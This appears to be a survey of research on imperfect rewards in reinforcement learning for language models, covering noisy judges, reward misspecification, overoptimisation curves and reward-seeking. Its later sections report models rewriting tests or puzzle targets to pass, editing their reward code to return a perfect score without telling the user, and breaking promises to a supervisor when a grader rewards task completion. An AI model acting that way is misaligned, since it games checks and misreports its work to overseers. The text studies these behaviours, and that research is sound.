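The evidence is mixed on whether random false positives or random false negatives do more harm. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on GSM8K with false positive and false negative rates of up to 50% each, running each setting only once. They concluded that false negatives do more harm, but the equations they fitted to their results barely support this. In the equation for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 30% false positives alone would raise accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, and 30% false negatives alone would raise it by 7.8. Gains this large from errors are probably a product of fitting a simple curve. In the equation for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the same error rates would lower accuracy by 6.1 points for false positives and 2.1 for false negatives,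 the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

*Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment on code generation in which false positives also did more harm than false negatives. With the factor 1 − f − n fixed at 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues also asked whether more computation could make up for a faulty judge. With the same number of answers per question, the learner usually did worse with the faulty judge. But the larger model did better with 64 answers per question and a judge that made both kinds of error at a rate of 30% than with four answers and a perfect judge. More computation can therefore offset random errors, though in this case it took 16 times as many answers.

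Whether a judge wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects answers matters much more when its errors follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built particular faults into an otherwise perfect judge. When the judge rejected some right answers, training was slower but usually reached a similar result. In the most extreme case, the judge rejected every right answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

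False positives did lasting damage. When the judge also passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect judge. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with *conditional advantage*:

C(t) = the average true advantage of the answers that contain pattern t

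Most answers that began with "Certainly" solved the problem correctly, so rewarding the word did little direct harm. But once every answer contained it, every answer passed and the model had nothing more to learn from. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output. Rewarding these answers taught it to stop doing the arithmetic. A pattern also has to appear often enough for training to reinforce it.

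The same experiments show that a judge's initial error rate can be misleading. One judge accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one, and the model's accuracy levelled off. Another accepted answers within the same distance, but only on one side. It made fewer errors at the start but produced a worse model, probably because its errors all biased the model in the same direction.

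Arunkumar and colleagues also found that optimistic judges did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones with the same selection error and share of effective updates. The ratio was 3.2 in the second set of runs, but its size is very uncertain because the confidence interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. A plausible reason is that a false positive rewards a bad habit the model can repeat. After a false negative, the model only misses a reward and may find another correct answer that passes.

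### When random rewards raise scores

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gain from random rewards is unexpected because a judge that passes answers at random has a selection error of 0.5, so the model should learn nothing from it.

*Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations for the gains. The original paper's explanation is that the limit on the size of each update strengthens habits the model already has, including reasoning in the style of computer code. A reply argued that the model had probably seen the test during its earlier training. Given 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable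 gains. A third group of researchers argued that the update limit has too small an effect to explain the gains, and that the strength of the starting model matters more. They also found gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

Contamination explains why the gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition and why Llama models gained little or got worse. It doesn't explain how random marks, which contained no information about which answers were correct, could bring out answers the model had memorised. Something in the training procedure still has to move the model in a consistent direction, so the first two explanations may both be partly right.

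This makes other results on faulty judges harder to interpret, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. So a rise in score under heavy noise may reflect abilities or memorised answers that almost any training would have brought out.

Including purely random rewards in the same experiment helps show whether a model is learning from the correct ones. In one study the survey covers, Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.9% on MATH-500 with no rewards flipped and 72.0% with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped. With 50% flipped, which makes the rewards random, it learned nothing, so its success at 40% depended on the correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% in the same study, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Rahman and colleagues attribute such differences between Qwen and Llama to what the models learned before reinforcement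 learning.

### Whether an imperfect judge is good enough

An imperfect judge can be good enough if its errors are close to random and the developer can train for longer. Much of the apparent disagreement about how harmful errors are comes from studies of other kinds of error. *Checking the Checkers* contrasts the work on random flips with a paper that calls noisy data destructive. That paper used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Training on them lowered performance by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A wrong reference rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up, whereas random flips change from one attempt to the next. But these figures don't show that wrong references do more harm than random flips at the same rate.

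An experiment on Python problems by Plesner and colleagues suggests that results for random errors don't carry over to every real judge. They replaced the tests with language models that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge did far more harm than randomly reversing 30% of the groups, although each result comes from a single run.

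Even random errors can permanently lower a model's accuracy if training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose that, under this penalty, training with a perfect judge multiplies the odds of a right answer by 100. A model that starts with 20% accuracy would reach 96%. If the judge instead flips 20% of its verdicts at random, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.6, and training multiplies the odds by 100^0.6, or about 16. Accuracy stops at 80%, however long training lasts.

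Such a penalty may help explain another result in the survey, in which random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. That study used a penalty and a fixed amount of training, and left out the usual limit on each update. Restoring the limit in a short test recovered about 6 points, so part of the loss came from the training method.

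## Reward misspecification: when a higher score means a worse outcome

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained neural networks to drive automated cars onto a simulated motorway. The aim was short journeys, but the reward was the cars' average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway then never had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the average journey took longer because of the stopped cars.

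The reward in this experiment measured average speed accurately, but average speed was the wrong thing to maximise. *Reward misspecification* is this kind of mismatch between the *true objective*, what the designers want, and the *proxy reward*, the measurable reward they use instead. A judge that passes any answer containing the word "Certainly" creates the same kind of mismatch. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that don't serve the true objective. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general warning that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

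Pan and colleagues describe three ways to misspecify a reward. A designer can include the right considerations but weigh them wrongly, for example by penalising harsh acceleration too lightly. They can measure the wrong quantity, such as speed instead of journey time. Or they can measure the right quantity in too small an area, as when a city monitors only its motorways, which may push congestion onto local streets.

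### Other reasons for a bad outcome

A bad outcome doesn't by itself show that the reward is misspecified. If a car misjudges a gap while merging and holds everyone up, the average speed used as the reward falls along with the true objective. The low reward is correct here, and it teaches the learner to avoid the mistake.

A misspecified reward also differs from a noisy one. Stopping on the slip road earns a high reward every time, while a speed sensor that reads too high or too low at random makes errors that favour no particular manoeuvre.

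A learner can also learn the wrong behaviour from a correct reward. Suppose a car's reward correctly favours shorter journeys, but every slip road in training joins from the same side. The car may learn to steer towards that side, and then fail on a road with the opposite layout. Training on more varied roads should correct this, because the failure would earn a low reward. With a misspecified reward, more training can make the behaviour worse.

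### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) be the average returns of a policy π under the proxy and the true reward. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true return.

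"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy reward hackable if one choice can score higher than another while being worth less. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is not hackable. If the proxy counts only the attic, it becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. A reward can therefore leave things out harmlessly, but only if together they are worth no more than any single thing it includes.

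This comparison covers only robots that make a fixed choice of rooms. Most learners choose at random, with probabilities that training adjusts, and this makes hackability much harder to avoid. Suppose a language model can solve a problem, bluff with a plausible answer, or leave the page blank, with these returns:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Always solve | 1 | 1 |
| Always bluff | 0.7 | 0.4 |
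| Always leave blank | 0 | 0 |
| Solve 55% of the time, otherwise leave blank | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The proxy ranks the first three policies correctly, so it isn't hackable if they are the only options. But if the model moves from the mixed policy in the last row to bluffing, the proxy return rises from 0.55 to 0.7 while the true return falls from 0.55 to 0.4. Such a mixture exists whenever the proxy and the true reward place bluffing at different points between the worst and best policies.

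A proxy is unhackable if raising its return never lowers the true return. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (policies that may choose actions at random), this holds in only two cases. In the first, the proxy's returns differ from the true returns only in their zero point and unit. In the second, one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return and so provides nothing to learn from. The result still holds if we consider only policies that the proxy rates as nearly optimal, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

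The theorem doesn't apply to a finite set of policies, such as the robot's eight choices of rooms. For such sets, Skalse and colleagues claimed that every reward has a useful proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this claim by adding a condition. If each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. If they do, every reward that distinguishes the policies ranks them in order along the line, in one direction or the other, so any two such rewards rank them in either the same order or opposite orders. The paper also extends the theorem to learners that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. Over large sets of policies, a learner with a wrong model can rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the reward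 is correct.

### Whether real learners reach the bad policies

One objection is that a learner visits only a tiny fraction of the possible policies, which may not include the pair that makes a proxy hackable. A training run of 1,000 updates, for example, passes through at most 1,001 policies. Skalse and colleagues accept much of this objection. Their definition counts a proxy as hackable even if the learner would never find the only truly better policy. For instance, a dishwashing robot's reward doesn't account for solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

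One response is to apply the definition to fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to only two, the best policy according to the repaired proxy and a trusted reference policy. A proxy passes if its best policy is no worse than the reference under the true reward. This guarantee is much weaker, but it covers the policy that training is meant to produce.

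The theorem shows that staying close to a good starting policy does not guarantee safety. For almost every proxy, any neighbourhood of policies, however small, contains a pair that the proxy ranks wrongly. But training does not necessarily move in a harmful direction. A small step in the direction that raises the proxy fastest lowers the true return only if that direction is more than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true return fastest. Wilson and colleagues found that this can happen when a common rule flips enough of the verdicts. Only experiments can show how often training makes a harmful change.

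### What happens as optimisation pressure grows

Optimisation pressure is how hard training or selection pushes up the proxy score. Measuring its effects takes many judgements of true quality, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores, the *gold* scores, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on the larger model's comparisons and used them as proxies.

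They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL:

KL = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y))

Here P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the new policy and the starting policy. KL is measured in nats and is zero if the policies are identical. If a program draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score (*best-of-n* selection), the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers.

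With d as the square root of the KL, the gold score rose and then fell along these curves:

- Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α measures how quickly the policy improves at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gold score later.

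Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n selection. The gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which takes about 147 answers, and disappears when d is 4, which would take about 24 million. In general, the best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL of its peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing KL across the two methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement. They chose their best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000.

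Random noise doesn't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus unrelated noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer with a proxy score 2 points above average then has an expected gold score 1 point above average, and noise accounts for the other point. A higher proxy score therefore still means a higher gold score on average.

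Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher. It then keeps rewarding length even when more text no longer helps. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, as we would expect if they scored unfamiliar answers more accurately.

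These curves describe the gap between two reward models. The large model may also differ from what people want, so a real system could start to get worse earlier than the curves show.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. The formula used for reinforcement learning predicted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

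Gao and colleagues found that more comparison data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then the average gain satisfies

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new question. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), the data don't contain enough information to make further movement worthwhile. With p at 1, this happens at 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and at 13.3 nats for 300,000. So 500 times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

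To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label the comparisons and trained proxies with up to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gain grew with the square root of ln M, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional to ln M fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. They selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, so the formula remains untested for reinforcement learning.

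### Sudden changes with capability

Gao and colleagues' curves are smooth, but in the motorway experiment the average speed jumped and journey times suddenly got worse as the networks got larger. Pan and colleagues call such an abrupt change a *phase transition*. They built nine proxies for four tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Five of the proxies led to policies that did badly on the true reward, and four of those five had phase transitions.

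Measuring the wrong quantity caused problems in three of four cases, using the wrong weights in one of four, and measuring too small an area in the only case tested. There are too few cases to rank the kinds of misspecification. In most cases, the proxy and true reward were strongly correlated, so a high correlation before training is weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimize.

Other forms of capability mattered besides network size. In the Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, cars that could control their acceleration more precisely earned about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward.

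The pandemic task shows how much these results depend on the choice of true reward. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. It did worse on the true reward because that reward also included a political penalty for restricting people before they saw signs of danger. A designer who gave this penalty less weight might have preferred the larger network.

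Gao and colleagues found no such effect of size in language models, though they compared only two sizes. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its highest gold score at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. The results may differ from Pan's because Pan's larger networks could carry out strategies that the smaller ones couldn't, while both of Gao's models could already write the kinds of answers that the reward model overrated.

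### Why a penalty on drift can fail

Developers often try to limit overoptimisation by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this worked no better than stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from the starting model, with or without the penalty, though they caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

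Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely if the judge's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of a huge error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the starting model's chance of writing an answer that scores above t is 1/t², and the highest scores all come from judge errors. A new policy behaves like the starting model 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it writes only answers that score above 1,000, in the same relative proportions as the starting model. These answers score 2,000 on average, so the policy's average score is about 20 points higher, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.08 nats.

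A more extreme policy has an even smaller penalty. If it writes an answer scoring above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 attempts, the average score again rises by about 20, but the KL is only 0.00015 nats. True quality hardly changes under either policy, because nearly all the answers are unchanged. If the scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the first policy would have a KL of about 5,000 nats, and any ordinary penalty would rule it out.

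Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. But errors usually are related to quality. For example, a reward model may overrate long answers, and length also affects how good an answer is. The falling curves that Gao and colleagues found could therefore occur even if errors are light-tailed.

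Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, and the scores from both seemed to be light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the starting model was extremely unlikely to produce the highest-scoring ones. Using the top-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of divergence from the starting model and raised the average score by only about 0.02. So this failure has been proven possible but wasn't observed in those models. Other policies could also do well under the penalty, and training might not find one that fails this way.

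Replacing KL with the *Rényi divergence* can help, because it more heavily penalizes making a very rare answer much more probable. At order 2, both policies in the example have a divergence of about 4.6 nats, so the more extreme one no longer gets a smaller penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that such a penalty limits the average reward for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for ones as heavy as in this example. In their experiments, higher-order versions reduced reward inflation and kept the proxy closer to the gold score than KL did.

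Capping the reward also removes the problem. A pass/fail verifier already caps the reward at 1, but a learner can still earn that 1 with wrong answers.

### How exploitation grows

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when wrong answers come to dominate the answers that a fixed verifier accepts. The paper assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which it calls *hacks*. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Correct answers and hacks earn the same reward, so the verifier does not keep q from rising.

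Each group of answers has an average direction in which moving the model's parameters makes that group more probable. Call these directions s_H for hacks, s_G for correct answers and s_N for rejected ones. If training follows the exact average update in very small steps, q grows precisely when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The second term, *hack bias*, reflects the current share of accepted answers that are hacks. The larger that share, the more of the update comes from hacks. This term is never negative.

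The first term, *leakage*, reflects what hacks have in common with correct answers. It is positive if a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones favours hacks even more. Suppose correct answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, and hacks are longer still. Rewarding correct answers then encourages length, which helps the hacks most. Leakage can also be negative and work against the hack bias.

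In the simplest case, a model chooses among one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, with a separate adjustable parameter for each. Leakage is then −1 and the squared distance |s_H − s_G|² is 2, so hacks gain share only if q is above one half. A model that gives the correct answer 20% of the time and the hack 10% of the time will move towards the correct answer, or towards the hack if those percentages are swapped. In a real network, the answers share parameters, which can raise leakage and lower the threshold. If leakage is positive, hacks gain share however rare they are.

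Hacks and correct answers can both become more common at first, because both can replace rejected answers. In simulations of one-step choices by Moya and colleagues, the result depended on how many of the accepted answers were hacks at the start. At 10%, the share of correct answers kept rising. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout.

The researchers also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. The model had first learned from a mixture of rejected answers and equal numbers of correct answers and hacks. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to new problems, but only 2.2% were correct. Because the researchers had planted both the hint and the early hacks, this result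 shows how far exploitation can go but doesn't measure how often it happens. The rewards alone would not have revealed the problem, since correct answers would have scored just as well.

### Which flaw the learner finds first

A judge usually has several flaws, and the most serious one on paper may never matter. A learner can exploit a flaw only if it sometimes writes the kind of answer that the judge wrongly accepts. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply how often the learner produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. They call the product *exposure*:

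exposure = answers per training step × share with the pattern × share of those accepted

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. If 1% of them consist of the words "Thought process:" and the judge accepts 60% of those, it rewards about 1.5 such answers per step on average. If 0.2% consist of a lone brace and the judge accepts 95% of those, it rewards about 0.5 per step. If the model learns to exploit either pattern, it should exploit the first one sooner because it is rewarded more often, even though the judge is much more likely to accept a lone brace.

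In the main experiments, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited within 300 steps, so neither value would be worrying by that standard. If the model wrote "Thought process:" 2% of the time, the exposure would be 3.1, which is above 1.92.

Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main training runs with seven judges and 14 patterns. Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of these runs, and the one that the model produced most often came first in only 2. In six further runs, the researchers chose pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of its two factors gave opposite predictions, and the prediction based on exposure was correct every time.

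Exposure also helped predict when exploitation would become visible. In the main runs, this happened after a pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards, so patterns with higher exposure took fewer steps. But exposure doesn't fully predict what happens next. Once the first pattern appears in most answers, another that the model still produces can replace it if the judge accepts that one even more often.

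All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, rather than on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. GRPO gave an accepted answer about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems, where fewer answers in a group passed, as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference in exploitation.

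A judge's overall accuracy again predicted poorly whether the learner would exploit it. On hard problems, the learner exploited a 97.9%-accurate judge in all three runs, but a 93.3%-accurate judge in only one of three.

The main limitation is that Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers contained any of them, which would give a total exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepted them all. Runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. The experiment used one model with 1.5 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how often larger models would produce such patterns by themselves, or whether exposure would predict hacks that nobody had listed in advance.

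### Habits carried over from earlier training

Fine-tuning a model on another model's answers can accidentally teach it such patterns. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using a programming version of the Countdown number puzzle. The model receives one file with the numbers and the target, and another with the test that checks the solution. It can pass the test by solving the puzzle or by changing either file. A separate program checks every solution against the original puzzle, so the researchers know which passes are false.

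OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 16,000 solutions. Keeping only those that passed the test, a common way to prepare training data, left 15,599. The model had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and about 1.2% of the remaining examples were cheats that had passed the test.

Without fine-tuning on bad examples, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After the fine-tuning, models that had resisted cheated at a rate near zero at first, but several began to exploit the test within 100 steps. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, cheated 80% to 90% of the time during training and more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated, and some smaller models stayed below 20%, so exposure to bad examples isn't enough by itself to make a model cheat.

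The share of examples that showed cheating also mattered. Khalifa and colleagues replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of 2,000 examples with examples of cheating. Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share and at roughly 45% to 52% with the larger shares. Llama-3.2-3B's rate reached about 80% in every case, but took longer with fewer examples of cheating.

The examples also seem to have taught a particular way to cheat. One model that learned to cheat after fine-tuning almost always rewrote the test so that its answer would pass. Another, which learned to cheat during reinforcement learning alone, left the test unchanged and altered the puzzle's target to match a sum it could do.

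A model trained with some bad examples can still avoid this outcome if the reward contains other information. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzle with demonstrations, 10% of which were cheats. A model trained only on the test result quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a reward for resembling the demonstrations kept cheating to a minimum and brought accuracy close to that of a model trained on the true reward. This probably worked because 90% of the demonstrations were honest, so a model that cheated most of the time no longer resembled them. According to the paper, the method may not always prevent hacking. It also depends on demonstrations that mostly show the desired behaviour.

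## Tampering with the reward and acting for the grader

Some models in the Countdown experiments cheated by rewriting the test that checked their answers. This is *reward tampering*: changing the judge, its inputs or its record instead of the work being judged. A learner can also exploit a flaw in the judge without changing it, by producing bad work that the judge scores highly. A *reward-seeking* learner chooses its behaviour based on what it believes the judge rewards, whether or not the judge has a flaw.

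### An example of each

In 2016 Amodei and Clark trained a program to play a boat-racing game. It learned to circle a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, earning many points but losing every race. The program exploited a flaw in the scoring without changing the scoring itself.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) gives an example of tampering. A model had access to the code that calculated its reward. It edited the code to return a perfect score of 100 every time, and didn't tell the user.

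*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of reward-seeking. The researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

Each kind of behaviour can occur without the other two. The boat program didn't alter its judge and had no notion of one. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary cleaning robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and so receives the maximum reward. The robot has altered its judge, even if the sensor measured cleanliness perfectly until it got wet and the robot found the shower by trial and error. A model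 that gives correct answers only because it believes an accurate grader rewards them is seeking reward without exploiting or altering anything.

Successful tampering usually counts as reward hacking in the broad sense, since it raises the proxy reward without serving the true objective. But it doesn't depend on a flaw in the judge's verdicts, because a learner with enough access can overwrite a perfect judge. A model can also hack its reward without being reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about how its work earns a reward.

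### The corrupted reward channel

Everitt and colleagues gave the problem a formal model. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, but the learner sees only the observed reward

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

where C_s is the *corruption function* for that state. Where the reward channel works, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, C_s turns every reward into 1. Unlike random noise, this error is the same on every visit.

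Suppose the robot has 100 steps. Cleaning earns a true reward of 0.6 per step, and standing in the shower earns 0. A robot that maximises observed reward spends all its time in the shower, where it observes a total reward of 100 but earns a true reward of 0. Its *regret*, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy, is 60.

The robot can't solve this by distrusting high rewards. For every world it might be in, there is a mirror world where each state's true reward is 1 minus its original value, but corruption leaves the observed rewards unchanged. In the mirror of this example, the shower has a true reward of 1 and cleaning has a true reward of 0.4, but the robot still observes 1 and 0.6. It therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. If it stands in the shower, it earns a total true reward of 0 in the original world and 100 in the mirror world. If it cleans, it earns 60 and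 40. Whatever it does, the two totals add up to 100.

Everitt and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that, if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. They then made the problem easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, letting the learner move freely between states, and making high true rewards common. A learner that tried to work out the true reward from the observed one could still have nearly the greatest possible regret. A learner therefore needs some outside knowledge about which rewards to trust.

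The model treats the boat race and the broken sensor alike, since in both cases the observed reward is higher than the true one. It shows how corrupt rewards mislead a learner, but it doesn't distinguish a learner that altered its judge from one that found an existing flaw. It also defines a standard reinforcement learning agent as one that maximises observed reward, so the agent goes to the shower as soon as it knows that doing so raises the observed reward. Researchers disagree about whether real training produces an agent like that.

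### Whether reward becomes a goal

Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that ordinary training would tend to produce models that aim at reward. Because graders make mistakes, a model that aims at the grader's verdict can earn more reward than one that aims at what the designers want, so training should favour the first.

In an essay from the same year, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner objected to the assumption that a learner trained on reward will want reward. He starts by noting that a training program uses the reward to adjust the learner's parameters, and that the learner need not perceive it. For instance, the model that answered the question about the divisors of 360 never saw its marks.

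Turner's next premise is that each adjustment strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded behaviour. If a robot spots a can and picks it up, a reward for collecting litter strengthens spotting cans and reaching for them. So a thought about reward can grow stronger only if the learner already has that thought and it helps produce the behaviour. This can't happen in a robot that has no concept of its reward.

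The last premise is that a learner whose habits and goals are unrelated to reward can earn just as much of it as one that wants reward. Turner concludes that a high score isn't evidence that a learner wants reward, and that designers should ask what habits their rewards will strengthen. The argument doesn't rule out such a learner, but anyone who predicts one has to explain how training would produce it.

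The argument also implies that tampering is less likely than in the model of Everitt and colleagues. The robot has to stand in the shower before the false reward can teach it to go there. A robot that understood this and cared about litter would have a reason to stay out, because the false reward would change what it cared about.

Some experiments fit Turner's view well. Højmark and colleagues recall an agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, so it scored well in training without aiming at the reward or even at the coin.

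Turner's argument is less reassuring for language models, because they learn about tests, graders and reward functions before reinforcement learning begins, and training can then strengthen their thoughts about reward. Several leading models have reasoned during training about what a grader would reward, without being prompted to. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Awareness alone doesn't establish reward-seeking, because a model can be aware of a grader without trying to score well.

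### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

A model that aims to satisfy its grader is hard to tell from one that aims to do the task well, because both do good work when the grader rewards good work. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained the model further on invented articles, papers and textbooks that treated the belief as fact, because a capable model may suspect a trick if the belief is only stated in the prompt.

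Changing one belief isn't enough. Suppose the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, and the model starts to use them. It may want to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like list comprehensions, or simply have them in mind after reading so much about them. The documents therefore also described another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, with the opposite preference. The researchers trained two copies of the same model and swapped the two preferences in the second copy. They then calculated

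grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is a feature such as list comprehensions, and ¬f is its opposite, such as ordinary loops. G_f means that the grader prefers f, and D_¬f means that the other authority prefers ¬f. The rate is how often the model's outputs have f rather than ¬f.

If the first copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30% of the time, the grader gap is 50 percentage points. A model that keeps to its own style has a gap of zero, and one that follows the other authority's preference instead of the grader's has a negative gap.

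The team applied this test to saved versions of a model from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On three features of coding style, the grader gap tended to rise from early versions to late ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed near zero and changed much less. So training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

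The effect extended to honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish the task without it. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives these results:

| Version of the model | Broke its promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
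|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

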